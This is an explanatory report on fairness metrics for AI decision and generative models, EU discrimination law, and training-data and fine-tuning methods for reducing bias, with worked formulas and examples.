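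Even choosing which characteristic to test can be difficult. Suppose a screener selects 60% of white women and Black men but only 40% of white men and Black women, and the four groups are equally large. Men and women then have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white applicants, so separate tests for sex and race show no disparity. EU law may not help the Black women in this example. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a rule cannot discriminate through the combined effect of age and sexual orientation if it doesn't discriminate on either ground alone. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) treats it as an open question how far the Court recognises discrimination against such combinations.

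### Measures for decisions

*Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) explains the common measures using a model that picks applicants for interview. In the formulas below, P(selected | woman) is the probability that the model selects an applicant, given that she is a woman.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(selected | man) = P(selected | woman)

Equalised odds takes account of who is actually suitable for the job. It requires the model to select suitable men and suitable women at the same rate, and to make the same proportion of mistakes among unsuitable men and women:

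P(selected | suitable, man) = P(selected | suitable, woman)

P(selected | unsuitable, man) = P(selected | unsuitable, woman)

A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the first of these two lines.

Calibration applies to models that give each person a score between 0 and 1. It requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. If the model gives a group of women a score of 0.8, then 80% of them should turn out to be suitable, and likewise for men:

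P(suitable | score s, man) = P(suitable | score s, woman) = s, for every score s

Each of these criteria sounds reasonable, but a model generally can't satisfy them all. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are suitable. A screener selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones, whatever their sex, so it satisfies equalised odds.

| | Men | Women |
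|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 10 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Suitable people among those selected | 80% | 63% |

The screener fails demographic parity because it selects men and women at different rates. It also fails calibration, with selection treated as a high score, because a selected man has an 80% chance of being suitable and a selected woman has a 63% chance.

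Better engineering would not solve this. Let p be the share of a group that is suitable, t the share of suitable people whom the model selects, and f the share of unsuitable people whom it selects. Then:

selection rate = pt + (1 − p)f

suitable share of those selected = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

Equalised odds means that t and f are the same for both groups. When p differs between them, the selection rates can be equal only if t = f, which makes the model no better than a lottery at finding suitable people. The suitable share of those selected can be equal only if f = 0, and the suitable share of those rejected can be equal only if t = 1. Only a screener that makes no mistakes can therefore satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. That screener still fails demographic parity, because it selects 50 men and 30 women. Meding credits the original proofs of such conflicts to Chouldechova and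 to Kleinberg and colleagues.

The conflict lets companies choose a measure that makes their models look fair, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". The vendor of the screener above could truthfully advertise that it satisfies equalised odds, even though the ratio of its selection rates is 0.76, below the American four-fifths guideline.

Demographic parity is usually the starting point for legal purposes. Equalised odds and calibration require the employer to know who is suitable, but it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. The records it does have may be biased. If only 30 women count as suitable because past managers underrated women, a model can satisfy equalised odds perfectly and still underrate them. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) points out that the tests in European judgments do not need records of who is suitable.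 Suitability comes up later, when the employer tries to justify the difference in selection rates.

### The four-fifths test and small samples

The four-fifths guideline turns demographic parity into a ratio with a minimum. Suppose a CV screener selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

The screener would have had to select 48 women to reach the minimum of 0.80. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 102 successful applicants were drawn at random from all 200, a gap at least this large between the sexes would appear in fewer than 2% of draws.

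Now suppose a small firm receives 20 applications, and the screener selects 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, slightly worse than before. But selecting ten of the applicants at random would produce a gap at least this large about two-thirds of the time. If the screener had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the firm would have passed. With only ten people per group, the ratio is weak evidence for or against bias.

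Wachter and colleagues note that when a system affects millions of people, almost any difference between groups becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. A sensible test therefore reports the size of the gap as well as its statistical significance.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. A lender that approves 98% of men and 90% of women has an approval ratio of 0.92 and passes comfortably, although it rejects women five times as often as men.

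### Counterfactual pairs

Selection rates compare groups of real applicants, who may differ in many ways besides sex. A counterfactual pair removes those other differences. The tester takes a CV, makes a copy in which only the name changes, say from James to Emily, and gives both versions to the model. Over n pairs:

average gap = (1/n) × sum of (score with man's name − score with woman's name)

An average gap near zero is necessary but not sufficient for fairness, because opposite biases can cancel out. A model that favours men by ten points for engineering jobs and women by ten points for nursing jobs can have an average gap of zero. Testers should also report the average size of the gap regardless of direction, or how often changing the name reverses the decision. They should run each CV through a language model several times, because random token sampling can change the score even when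 the name stays the same.

This measure is the closest of those here to the legal definition of direct discrimination, but it misses most indirect discrimination. If a model penalises career gaps, both copies of a mother's CV contain the same gap and get the same low score, so the pair passes.

For the same reason, a company can pass the test by deleting names and other explicit signs of sex before the model reads the CV. Waller and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and warn that other details may stand in for the missing characteristic. Years of experience, for example, correlate with age. A developer who wants to cover both kinds of discrimination needs both the pair test and the selection rates.

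### Measures for generated text and images

When a model draws an engineer, it has no applicants to select from and no single correct picture to match. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) defines three measures for this situation. They compare the model's output, Q, with a target, P, the collection of people or texts that the model should imitate. The shares of group a in Q and P are π_a(Q) and π_a(P), and δ is the tolerance.

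Equal group proportions means that every group appears equally often in the output:

|π_a(Q) − π_b(Q)| ≤ δ, for all groups a and b

Matching proportions means that each group appears as often as it does in the target:

|π_a(Q) − π_a(P)| ≤ δ, for every group a

Equal quality means that the model imitates every group about equally well, where D measures how far the model's version of a group is from the target's version:

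|D(P_a‖Q_a) − D(P_b‖Q_b)| ≤ δ, for all groups a and b

If women are 20% of the engineers in the target, a model's pictures of engineers must show 50% women under a requirement of equal proportions and 20% under a requirement of matching proportions. The 20% depends on the choice of target, which could be one country's workforce, the world's, or the training data. One of the datasets that Vérine and colleagues use contains Wikipedia biographies and is about 75% male, so a model that matches it preserves that imbalance.

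In work on image models, Smith and colleagues found the same three ideas under the names demographic parity, proportional representation and performance parity. "Demographic parity" therefore means equal selection rates for decisions but equal shares of the output for images.

The distance D is an f-divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

D(P‖Q) = sum over x of q(x) · f(p(x)/q(x))

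Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an item x in the target and in the model's output, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence includes an extra penalty for items that the model never produces. If the model's output distribution matches the target exactly, the ratio p(x)/q(x) is always 1 and the divergence is 0.

### Why correct proportions don't guarantee equal quality

When a model has the right proportions, its overall divergence is the average of the groups' divergences, weighted by their size:

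D(P‖Q) = sum over a of π_a · D(P_a‖Q_a)

Two models can match a target equally well on average but differ greatly in how well they match each group. Vérine and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line, where one group lies to the left of zero and the other to the right. The target has a bell curve on each side, centred at −0.5 and 0.5. The model is a single bell curve, rescaled so that exactly half of its points fall on each side, which makes the group proportions perfect. Among such models with an overall divergence of 1, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap), one fits both groups about equally well. Another has a divergence of 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other, so it matches the first almost perfectly and the second about as badly as possible.

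Their theorem extends the example to any target with equally large groups. For any achievable overall divergence ε and any gap γ smaller than ε, there is a model with overall divergence ε and perfect proportions whose divergence for one group exceeds that for every other group by at least γ. The paper calls the possible inequality arbitrary, which is slightly too strong because the guaranteed gap shrinks as the model improves overall.

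The averaging formula also limits each group's divergence to the overall divergence divided by the group's share of the population, so a low overall divergence protects small minorities the least. The limit is twice the overall figure for a group that makes up half the population, and twenty times the overall figure for a group that makes up 5%.

The theorem proves only that such models can exist, so Vérine and colleagues also tested real ones. They measured precision, the share of generated items that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of the real variety that the model covers. When diffusion models generated faces with the proportions of men and women held at the chosen values, the gap between the sexes reached 3.2 percentage points in precision and 9.7 in recall. (The recall figure comes from the appendix; the main text gives 7.7.) The gaps were larger when Llama and Gemma language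 models wrote biographies, reaching 25.4 points in precision and 15.1 in recall.

In most cases the output about women was more faithful but less varied. The paper links this to women being the minority. They are a minority in the biographies, but 56% of the faces are female, so group size alone cannot explain the pattern. The experiments cover one characteristic and two datasets, but they show that fixing the proportions leaves substantial quality gaps in ordinary models.

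A model that is equally bad for every group meets a target of equal quality, so the target should also include a minimum quality. Vérine and colleagues prove that enforcing equal quality ties the model's overall quality to the group that is hardest to imitate. Their preferred method, min-max training, focuses on the group for which the model currently performs worst.

### Declaring an ideal and setting a pass mark

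Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness" from "threshold fairness". In a study of target fairness, researchers choose an ideal, such as 50% women, and measure how far a model is from it. Threshold fairness adds a rule for deciding whether the model is close enough. They found that many studies of image models set an ideal but no threshold. Any reduction in the gap can then look like success, and nobody can tell when a developer has reduced it enough.

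The line between target fairness and threshold fairness is not always clear. Naik and Nushi found that image models came within 5% of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations. Smith and colleagues cite this study as an example of target fairness in one place and of threshold fairness in another. The 5% band describes the results, and it becomes a threshold only if missing it has a consequence, such as a delay to the model's release.

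A pass mark also determines how much testing a developer needs. Suppose the target is 50% women, give or take 5 points. If a model draws women in 50 of 100 pictures, the 95% margin of error is almost 10 points, so the test can't show that the model meets the target. With 400 pictures the margin is just under 5 points, and a result of exactly 50% barely passes. With 1,000 it is about 3 points, so a result slightly off 50% can also pass. These figures assume that the attribute classifier labels every picture correctly, and its errors add uncertainty that more pictures won't remove.

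The effect of a small sample depends on who has the burden of proof. In the example with 20 job applicants, the firm benefits from the small sample because nobody can show that its screener is biased. If the firm had to show that its screener was fair, the sample wouldn't help, because a finding of "no significant difference" in a small test is not evidence of equal treatment.

Smith and colleagues also criticise the ideals themselves, which researchers rarely justify. A 50/50 split and a match with workforce statistics reflect different values, and a model can meet either target while serving one group badly. Smith and colleagues ask researchers to explain their choice of target and the trade-offs involved.

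### Can EU law be reduced to a number?

The Court of Justice has avoided setting a general threshold. Wachter and colleagues reviewed its judgments and found mostly phrases such as "considerably more" women than men. Where percentages appear, they are high. The Court found indications of discrimination when women made up 80% of the people affected in one case and between 87% and 89% in others. One of its advisers thought that 60% would probably not be enough. A smaller disparity may be enough if it lasts a long time.

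The relevant population also changes from case to case. The Court rejected statistics about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that software cannot and should not decide whether a system breaks EU discrimination law. A developer who writes a threshold into code would be making a judgement that belongs to courts and regulators. But they also warn that without any standard, companies could choose whichever measure suits them. They propose standardising the evidence and leaving the decision to judges.

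They first compare two tests that are implicit in European judgments. Let A be the protected group's share of the people who benefit from a decision, and D its share of the people who lose out:

demographic disparity: D > A

negative dominance: D > 50% > A

The two tests give similar results for women, who are about half the population, but not for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and it makes a decision that harms all 10 Black employees. Under negative dominance, the disparity disappears once the decision also harms 10 white employees, because Black people are then no longer a majority of those harmed. Under demographic disparity, it disappears only if the decision harms all 100 white employees. Wachter and colleagues reject negative dominance because a minority's small size reduces the protection it gets under that test.

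They recommend a refinement, conditional demographic disparity, which makes the comparison among people who share some relevant attributes R:

D_R > A_R

One example is graduate admissions in the 1970s at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. In data from six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After an adjustment for department, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a small difference in their favour.

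The result depends heavily on which attributes are included in R as legitimate. Adjusting for department assumes that the university isn't responsible for how many places each department offers. An employer could use the same technique to hide a penalty on mothers by comparing only applicants with equally long career gaps. Choosing R is much the same task as deciding whether the employer has a justification, and the formula doesn't provide a way to make that choice.

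*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) is subtitled "Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree". Meding likewise writes that fundamental rights cannot be quantified and depend on the individual case, but expects technical standards to clarify some of the AI Act's provisions on bias. These positions are compatible. A company can use a numerical target to decide when to investigate, and a training objective needs one anyway, but meeting the target does not make a system lawful.

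### When should a model treat groups differently?

Many fairness tests count any difference between groups as a fault, which *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues is often wrong. The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it is mistaken. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The paper reviews 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and finds that 32 reward identical treatment.

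Their own suite contains eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four are descriptive and ask about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are normative and depend on values, such as which of two stereotypes is more harmful. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them alike. Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

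difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was appropriate)

Suppose a model answers 600 of the 1,000 questions in the first half correctly and makes 200 inappropriate distinctions in the second half. It scores 600/1,000 = 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one third on both measures.

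Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, which suggests that greater capability alone won't fix the problem.

They then added four published debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models, such as a request for answers free of bias and stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. The exception was a benchmark on asylum claims. Some models that had correctly stated that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

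The losses on factual questions are more convincing than the results on the normative benchmarks. Those benchmarks build in contestable views, for instance on affirmative action, and a model may score low because its answers reflect different views. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose which benchmarks to apply. Their experiment changed only the prompts, so it does not establish that fine-tuning for fairness causes the same losses. The models they tested are also now two years old.

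Fine-tuning a model to give identical answers to every counterfactual pair also trains it to give identical answers about the military draft. The remedy is for both the training data and the tests to include pairs whose correct answers differ.

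## What can be changed in the training data?

A generative model learns from examples, so one way to change its behaviour is to change the examples. Developers can make some examples count for more, add altered copies, remove harmful material or assemble a new collection. These methods are all called pre-processing, whether the data are for pretraining or fine-tuning. Most of them reduce measured bias in at least some experiments, but developers still can't predict from a dataset how biased the resulting model will be.

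### Reweighting

During training, a program calculates an error, called the loss, for each example and adjusts the model to reduce the total. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number. Giving an example a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice.

The classical formula comes from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, who devised it for classifiers. For a group a and an outcome y:

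w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of examples that would have this group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. Suppose an employer's records cover 50 men and 50 women, and it hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women.

| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Women hired | 10 | 2.00 | 20 |
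| Men rejected | 20 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Women rejected | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

In the weighted records the employer hired 40% of each sex, which pushes a model trained on them towards demographic parity.

A collection of portraits has no hiring decisions in it, only pictures. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, used importance weighting instead, a general statistical technique for making one sample stand in for another:

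w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of example x in a reference collection with the desired mix of people, and p_bias(x) is its probability in the large, biased collection. Suppose the large collection has 800 portraits of men and 200 of women, and the reference collection is evenly split. If the collections differ only in these proportions, each portrait of a man gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each portrait of a woman gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each group then has a total weight of 500.

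Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. The standard formula, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives 640, so the 1,000 weighted portraits carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones, and they still include only 200 different women. With a 98/2 split, each woman would need a weight of 25, and the model might begin to memorise the few it has. Reweighting can therefore correct the group proportions but leave a gap in quality between the groups.

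The example also assumes that every portrait is labelled. Web collections rarely include these labels, and automatic labels for ethnicity are unreliable. In the LAION-400M audit, the classifier that Girrbach and colleagues trained marked more than half of the detected people as "unclear" for race or ethnicity. On a sample that two people also labelled, the classifier's agreement with them was 0.64 (where 1 is perfect), about the same as their agreement with each other, 0.65. A better classifier wouldn't help much, because people often disagree about the correct label too.

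Choi and colleagues got round this with a classifier that never learns about groups at all. It only guesses whether a picture came from the reference collection or the biased one. If it trains on equal numbers from each, the weight is

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

where c(x) is the probability it gives to the reference collection. In the portrait example, women are 2.5 times as common in the reference collection, so an ideal classifier gives a woman's picture c = 2.5/3.5 = 0.714. The weight is 0.714/0.286 = 2.5, the same as before, and nobody had to label the women. The reference pictures keep a weight of 1, and the generator trains on both collections together.

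Choi and colleagues tested this on celebrity faces with a GAN, an older type of image generator. Compared with baselines of similar image quality, the method reduced bias by 49.3% on average when the dataset was more biased (0.9) and by 23.9% when it was less biased (0.8). A simpler method, telling the model which collection each picture came from and then requesting pictures like those in the reference collection, did not work.

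The reference collection now sets the fairness target, so if it contains almost no disabled people, the weights will not produce any. For a high-risk system, the weights would count as a corrective measure under Article 10 of the AI Act, but the provider should be able to explain why it chose that reference. A method that needs no ethnicity labels may also avoid some of the legal difficulties of using sensitive data, which a later section covers.

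### Swapping names and pronouns

Counterfactual augmentation adds the missing sentence to each counterfactual pair. For example, a program finds "The engineer finished his report" and adds "The engineer finished her report". If "he" occurred with "engineer" 90 times and "she" 10 times, each occurs 100 times after augmentation. A variant called counterfactual substitution replaces sentences with their counterfactuals instead of adding them, so the dataset stays the same size.

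The developer of a model that scores CVs can copy each CV in the training data, change the name, for example from James to Emily, and give the copy the same score. Like the pair test, this addresses direct discrimination but not a penalty for career gaps.

Swapping gendered words takes some grammatical care. "His" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his", and *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used a parser to tell the two apart. German is harder because the article and adjective change along with the noun, so "ein neuer Ingenieur" becomes "eine neue Ingenieurin". Mistakes with names can be harder to notice. Changing James to Lakisha alters the apparent ethnicity as well as the sex, so the paired names need to differ in only one respect.

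Swapping gendered words can produce grammatical sentences that are false or absurd. For example, "Henry VIII had six wives" becomes "Henry VIII had six husbands", and other swapped sentences describe men as pregnant or women as liable for the US military draft. Developers can exclude sentences about real people, sex-specific medicine and laws that mention sex, but no list of exclusions will catch every error. Article 10 also requires data to be as free of errors as possible, so someone should read a sample of the swapped sentences before training on them.

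Testing whether swapping works in pretraining takes a lot of computation. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced the amount needed by training small models on 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. One run took about 30 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with over 500 for BERT, a language model from 2018. They measured bias with two collections of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

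Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which made the dataset 59% larger. The model learned some grammar more slowly but nearly caught up when trained for longer, and its bias stopped growing, unlike in the original run. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. Ability fell by the same amount but bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction in bias came from the balancing, not the extra text. A more elaborate method, in which a second language model randomly rewrote references to gender and race, reduced bias further and slightly improved ability.

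They also used swapping in fine-tuning, by training finished models further on 10 million words of Wikipedia with swapped copies. This reduced bias in BERT and both small models, more for gender than for race, but with some loss of ability.

Nadkarni and colleagues worked with larger, more modern models, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. They went back to an early point in pretraining and found documents mentioning professions for which the model showed gender bias. They then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender and repeated that stretch of training. They tested how well the models identified whom a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Before the change, the models did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype.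 Afterwards, this gap was smaller for both models, in both male- and female-dominated professions, but it didn't disappear.

This is good causal evidence, because Nadkarni and colleagues compared each altered run with a repeat of the original. But they altered only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, and they tested the models immediately afterwards. A later section discusses whether such corrections survive further training.

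### Filtering and the missing women in DALL-E 2

Developers often remove violent, sexual or hateful material before training. This can also remove people, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described in 2022.

OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images, and set them to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, most of which did not break the company's rules. To check the effect, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data generated more men than women, while the model trained on the filtered data generated almost only men.

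OpenAI suspected two reasons why its filters had removed more images of women. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been more likely to flag pictures of women. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent, which confirmed that the filters had affected the sexes differently. Counting the words took a few minutes, even for hundreds of millions of captions.

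These percentages look too small to explain the CEO pictures by themselves. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%. Either the filters removed far more women from some contexts than from others, or something later magnified the loss. A large change in the images a particular prompt produces can evidently be hidden in an overall count.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance with a version of importance weighting. It gives the example of a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. The remaining data are two-thirds cats, and doubling the weight of each dog restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI used a classifier to estimate whether each image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier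 simple because a powerful one might have learned to reproduce the filter exactly.

OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights. On the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one, and in the weighted captions the changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% each. This only restored the unfiltered model's level of bias, so the model still depicted CEOs more often as men. The company acknowledged this and treated bias in the original data as a separate, harder problem.

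For the next version, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against generating women (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). By default, the new model disproportionately drew people who looked white, young and female. The system card doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, but the changes did not produce a balanced mix of people.

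Filtering can also reduce bias. In small-model experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, about 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting them lowered bias significantly and reduced the models' ability slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced ability equally but did not lower bias as much. A filter's effect also depends on what else it removes. A provider that must examine its data for bias should therefore count how often each group appears before and after every filter, preferably within each occupation or other context that matters for its product.

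### Curated and synthetic collections

A fine-tuner can also build a small collection from scratch. It might contain a few hundred captioned photographs of Nigerian weddings, chosen by people familiar with them, or portraits balanced by sex within each occupation. Balancing only the overall numbers is not enough, because if 450 of 500 men are engineers and 450 of 500 women are nurses, the model learns to associate engineering with men and nursing with women. The groups can also differ in other details. If all the photographs of female engineers come from stock photography and those of male engineers come from real building sites, the model may learn that female engineers always smile and wear clean helmets.

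Good photographs are slow to collect, so synthetic data is a tempting alternative. A developer can use an image model to generate 500 pictures of female engineers in a day. This corrects the proportions, but the dataset also inherits everything else about how that model depicts women. In the experiments by Vérine and colleagues described in the previous section, models' output about women was usually less varied than their output about men, and a dataset made from such output would have the same limitation.

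There is a hint of this in text. Besides deleting toxic sentences, Trhlik and colleagues tried having Llama 3.3, a much larger model, rewrite them politely. Training on the rewritten text improved ability slightly but reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting brought Llama's own style and biases into the data. They did not test this explanation, and the polite versions may simply have kept the original stereotypes. Biderman and colleagues list the general problem as unsolved. Synthetic data might make a bias harder to detect, or strengthen it as each generation of models learns from the last.

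Until someone settles this, a sensible precaution is to test synthetic examples like any other data and compare them with a set of real ones. In hiring, training on model-generated CVs and scores creates the kind of feedback loop that Article 10 specifically mentions.

### Why nobody can predict bias from a dataset

Suppose a developer wants an image model to draw women in each profession at the rate found in US workforce statistics. What share of the training pictures should show women is an open problem, according to Biderman and colleagues. Matching the target rate in the data isn't enough, and they know of no training method that reliably produces it in the output.

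An image model's output depends on more than its training data. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) prompted one version of Stable Diffusion with "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of denoising steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women changed almost fourfold while the data and weights stayed the same. In their experiments on small datasets with a known bias, the same trained model could show more or less bias than its data, depending on the settings.

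Language models have a different problem. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. Some were trained on mixtures of two large text collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline. If bias followed the data in a simple way, these models would be more biased than a model trained on one collection alone and less biased than a model trained on the other, in order of their proportions.

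| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet score (50% = no preference) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The 75% mixture was more biased than either original. Other changes had equally inconsistent effects. Removing Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality measure raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

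Some of this is probably noise. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten smaller models trained on identical data with different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix a model's starting weights and the order of its data. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.84 points on StereoSet and 1.21 on CrowS-Pairs. If the larger models vary as much, two of them would have to differ by about 2.3 points on StereoSet, or 3.4 on CrowS-Pairs, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A two-point improvement after one training run is therefore weak evidence that a change to the data helped. The 2.5-point gap between the 75% mixture and pure Dolma barely exceeds the StereoSet threshold, and a few gaps that large should appear by chance among 25 models. Scores for single topics are noisier, and the one for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points across seeds.

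A straight line predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion from the training data, and curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more. This comparison across hundreds of categories within finished models can show that a category with more women in the data tends to have more women in the output. It did not test what a new model would do after someone changed the data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images of non-white people occurred with each concept.

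Indirect links may account for some of the rest. If "engineer" often appears with "hard hat", and "hard hat" with men, a model could connect engineers with men even where the captions for engineers are balanced. Similarly, when Nadkarni and colleagues searched for recent documents mentioning both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and removed them, accuracy on those facts fell but stayed at least 30 points above a simple guessing baseline. The model was learning from documents the search did not find, and a bias audit based on the same kind of search probably misses relevant documents too.

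To predict how training data affects bias, researchers would need to train many small models on datasets that differ in one known respect, with several random seeds for each dataset, and fit a formula to the results. They would then test the formula by forecasting a larger model's bias before training it. AI companies already forecast a model's overall loss this way. At 30 hours a run, training a hundred small models would cost about as much as training six BERTs, so money is no longer much of an obstacle. It is harder to show that results from small models hold for large ones. Trhlik and colleagues found that a small model and BERT responded very similarly to debiasing methods (a correlation of 0.98), but BERT is itself tiny by current standards.

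For now, examining the data as Article 10 requires can reveal likely problems but can't show that a system is fair, so the provider still needs to test the finished model.

### What can a fine-tuner do without the pretraining data?

The first step is to check whether the training data are accessible. Anyone can search the training data of OLMo 2 or the K2 models, and LAION-400M is public. If the data are closed, the fine-tuner can sample the base model instead, for example by generating 1,000 pictures for each important prompt, to see roughly what needs correcting.

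A test for performance gaps between groups shouldn't alone decide which base model to fine-tune. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared how well CLIP models performed for men and women, and for lighter- and darker-skinned people, before and after researchers adapted the models to answer questions about images or write captions. When a base model performed better for one group, the adapted model did not consistently do so. A fine-tuner who picks the base model with the smallest gap may therefore gain nothing, and needs to test the adapted model on its actual task.

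The fine-tuner fully controls the fine-tuning data, and every method in this section works on them. OpenAI repaired DALL-E 2 by fine-tuning a model that had already learned from the skewed data. OpenAI could use the unfiltered images as a reference, but an outside fine-tuner has to supply its own reference collection and defend the choice.

The company should also fine-tune on both the corrected and the uncorrected data, with several seeds for each, since a single pair of runs may differ by chance. Using a small adapter keeps the compute manageable. A regulator could then see from the results what the company examined, what it changed and whether the change helped.

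## How is an image model fine-tuned to a chosen mix of people?

Developers can fine-tune an image model by generating pictures, measuring the mix of people in them, and adjusting the weights until that mix is close to the target. This lets them train on the model's output directly, which they can't reliably predict from its training data. Shen, Du and colleagues (2024) worked out how to do this for Stable Diffusion in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, and later papers still compare their methods with it. The method requires a list of prompts, an attribute classifier and a collection of real faces, but no labelled pictures of engineers or nurses.

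### Giving each picture a target

A target such as 50% women applies to a set of pictures, so the method has to turn it into a target for each picture. It starts by generating a batch from one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer, a person". The classifier then estimates the probability that each picture shows a woman.

Next, the program draws one label per picture from the target mix. For a 50/50 target, this is like tossing a coin for each picture to get "woman" or "man". It hands out the labels so that the pictures need to change as little as possible in total, which is a small optimal transport problem:

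choose the assignment σ that minimises: sum over i of |p_i − u_σ(i)|

Here p_i is the classifier's estimate for picture i, and u_σ(i) is the label it receives. With two groups, the "woman" labels go to the pictures that already look most like women.

The number of "woman" labels varies from draw to draw, so the program averages over all possible draws. In a batch of four, the top-ranked picture gets a "woman" label unless all four tosses come up "man", which happens on average once in 16 draws. The second picture gets one only if at least two tosses come up "woman", and so on.

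| Rank by probability of "woman" | Chance of a "woman" label | Target | Confidence | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15/16 | Woman | 0.94 | Yes |
| 2 | 11/16 | Woman | 0.69 | No |
| 3 | 5/16 | Man | 0.69 | No |
| 4 | 1/16 | Man | 0.94 | Yes |

The last column uses a confidence threshold of 0.8, the value Shen and colleagues chose for gender. Their batches had 24 pictures, so this threshold selects the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked and leaves out the middle four. Forcing every batch to split exactly in half would be stricter than the target requires, because even a perfectly balanced model produces uneven batches.

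The distributional alignment loss is then

L_align = (1/N) × sum, over pictures with c_i ≥ C, of −ln h(y_i | x_i)

where N is the batch size, c_i the confidence, C the threshold, and h(y_i | x_i) the probability that the classifier gives to picture i's target group. Suppose all four pictures show men, and the classifier's probabilities of "woman" are 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The loss is (1.20 + 0.02)/4 = 0.31. Almost all of it comes from the first picture, which training pushes to look more like a woman. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02, the loss would be only 0.01, because the batch already has the right mix.

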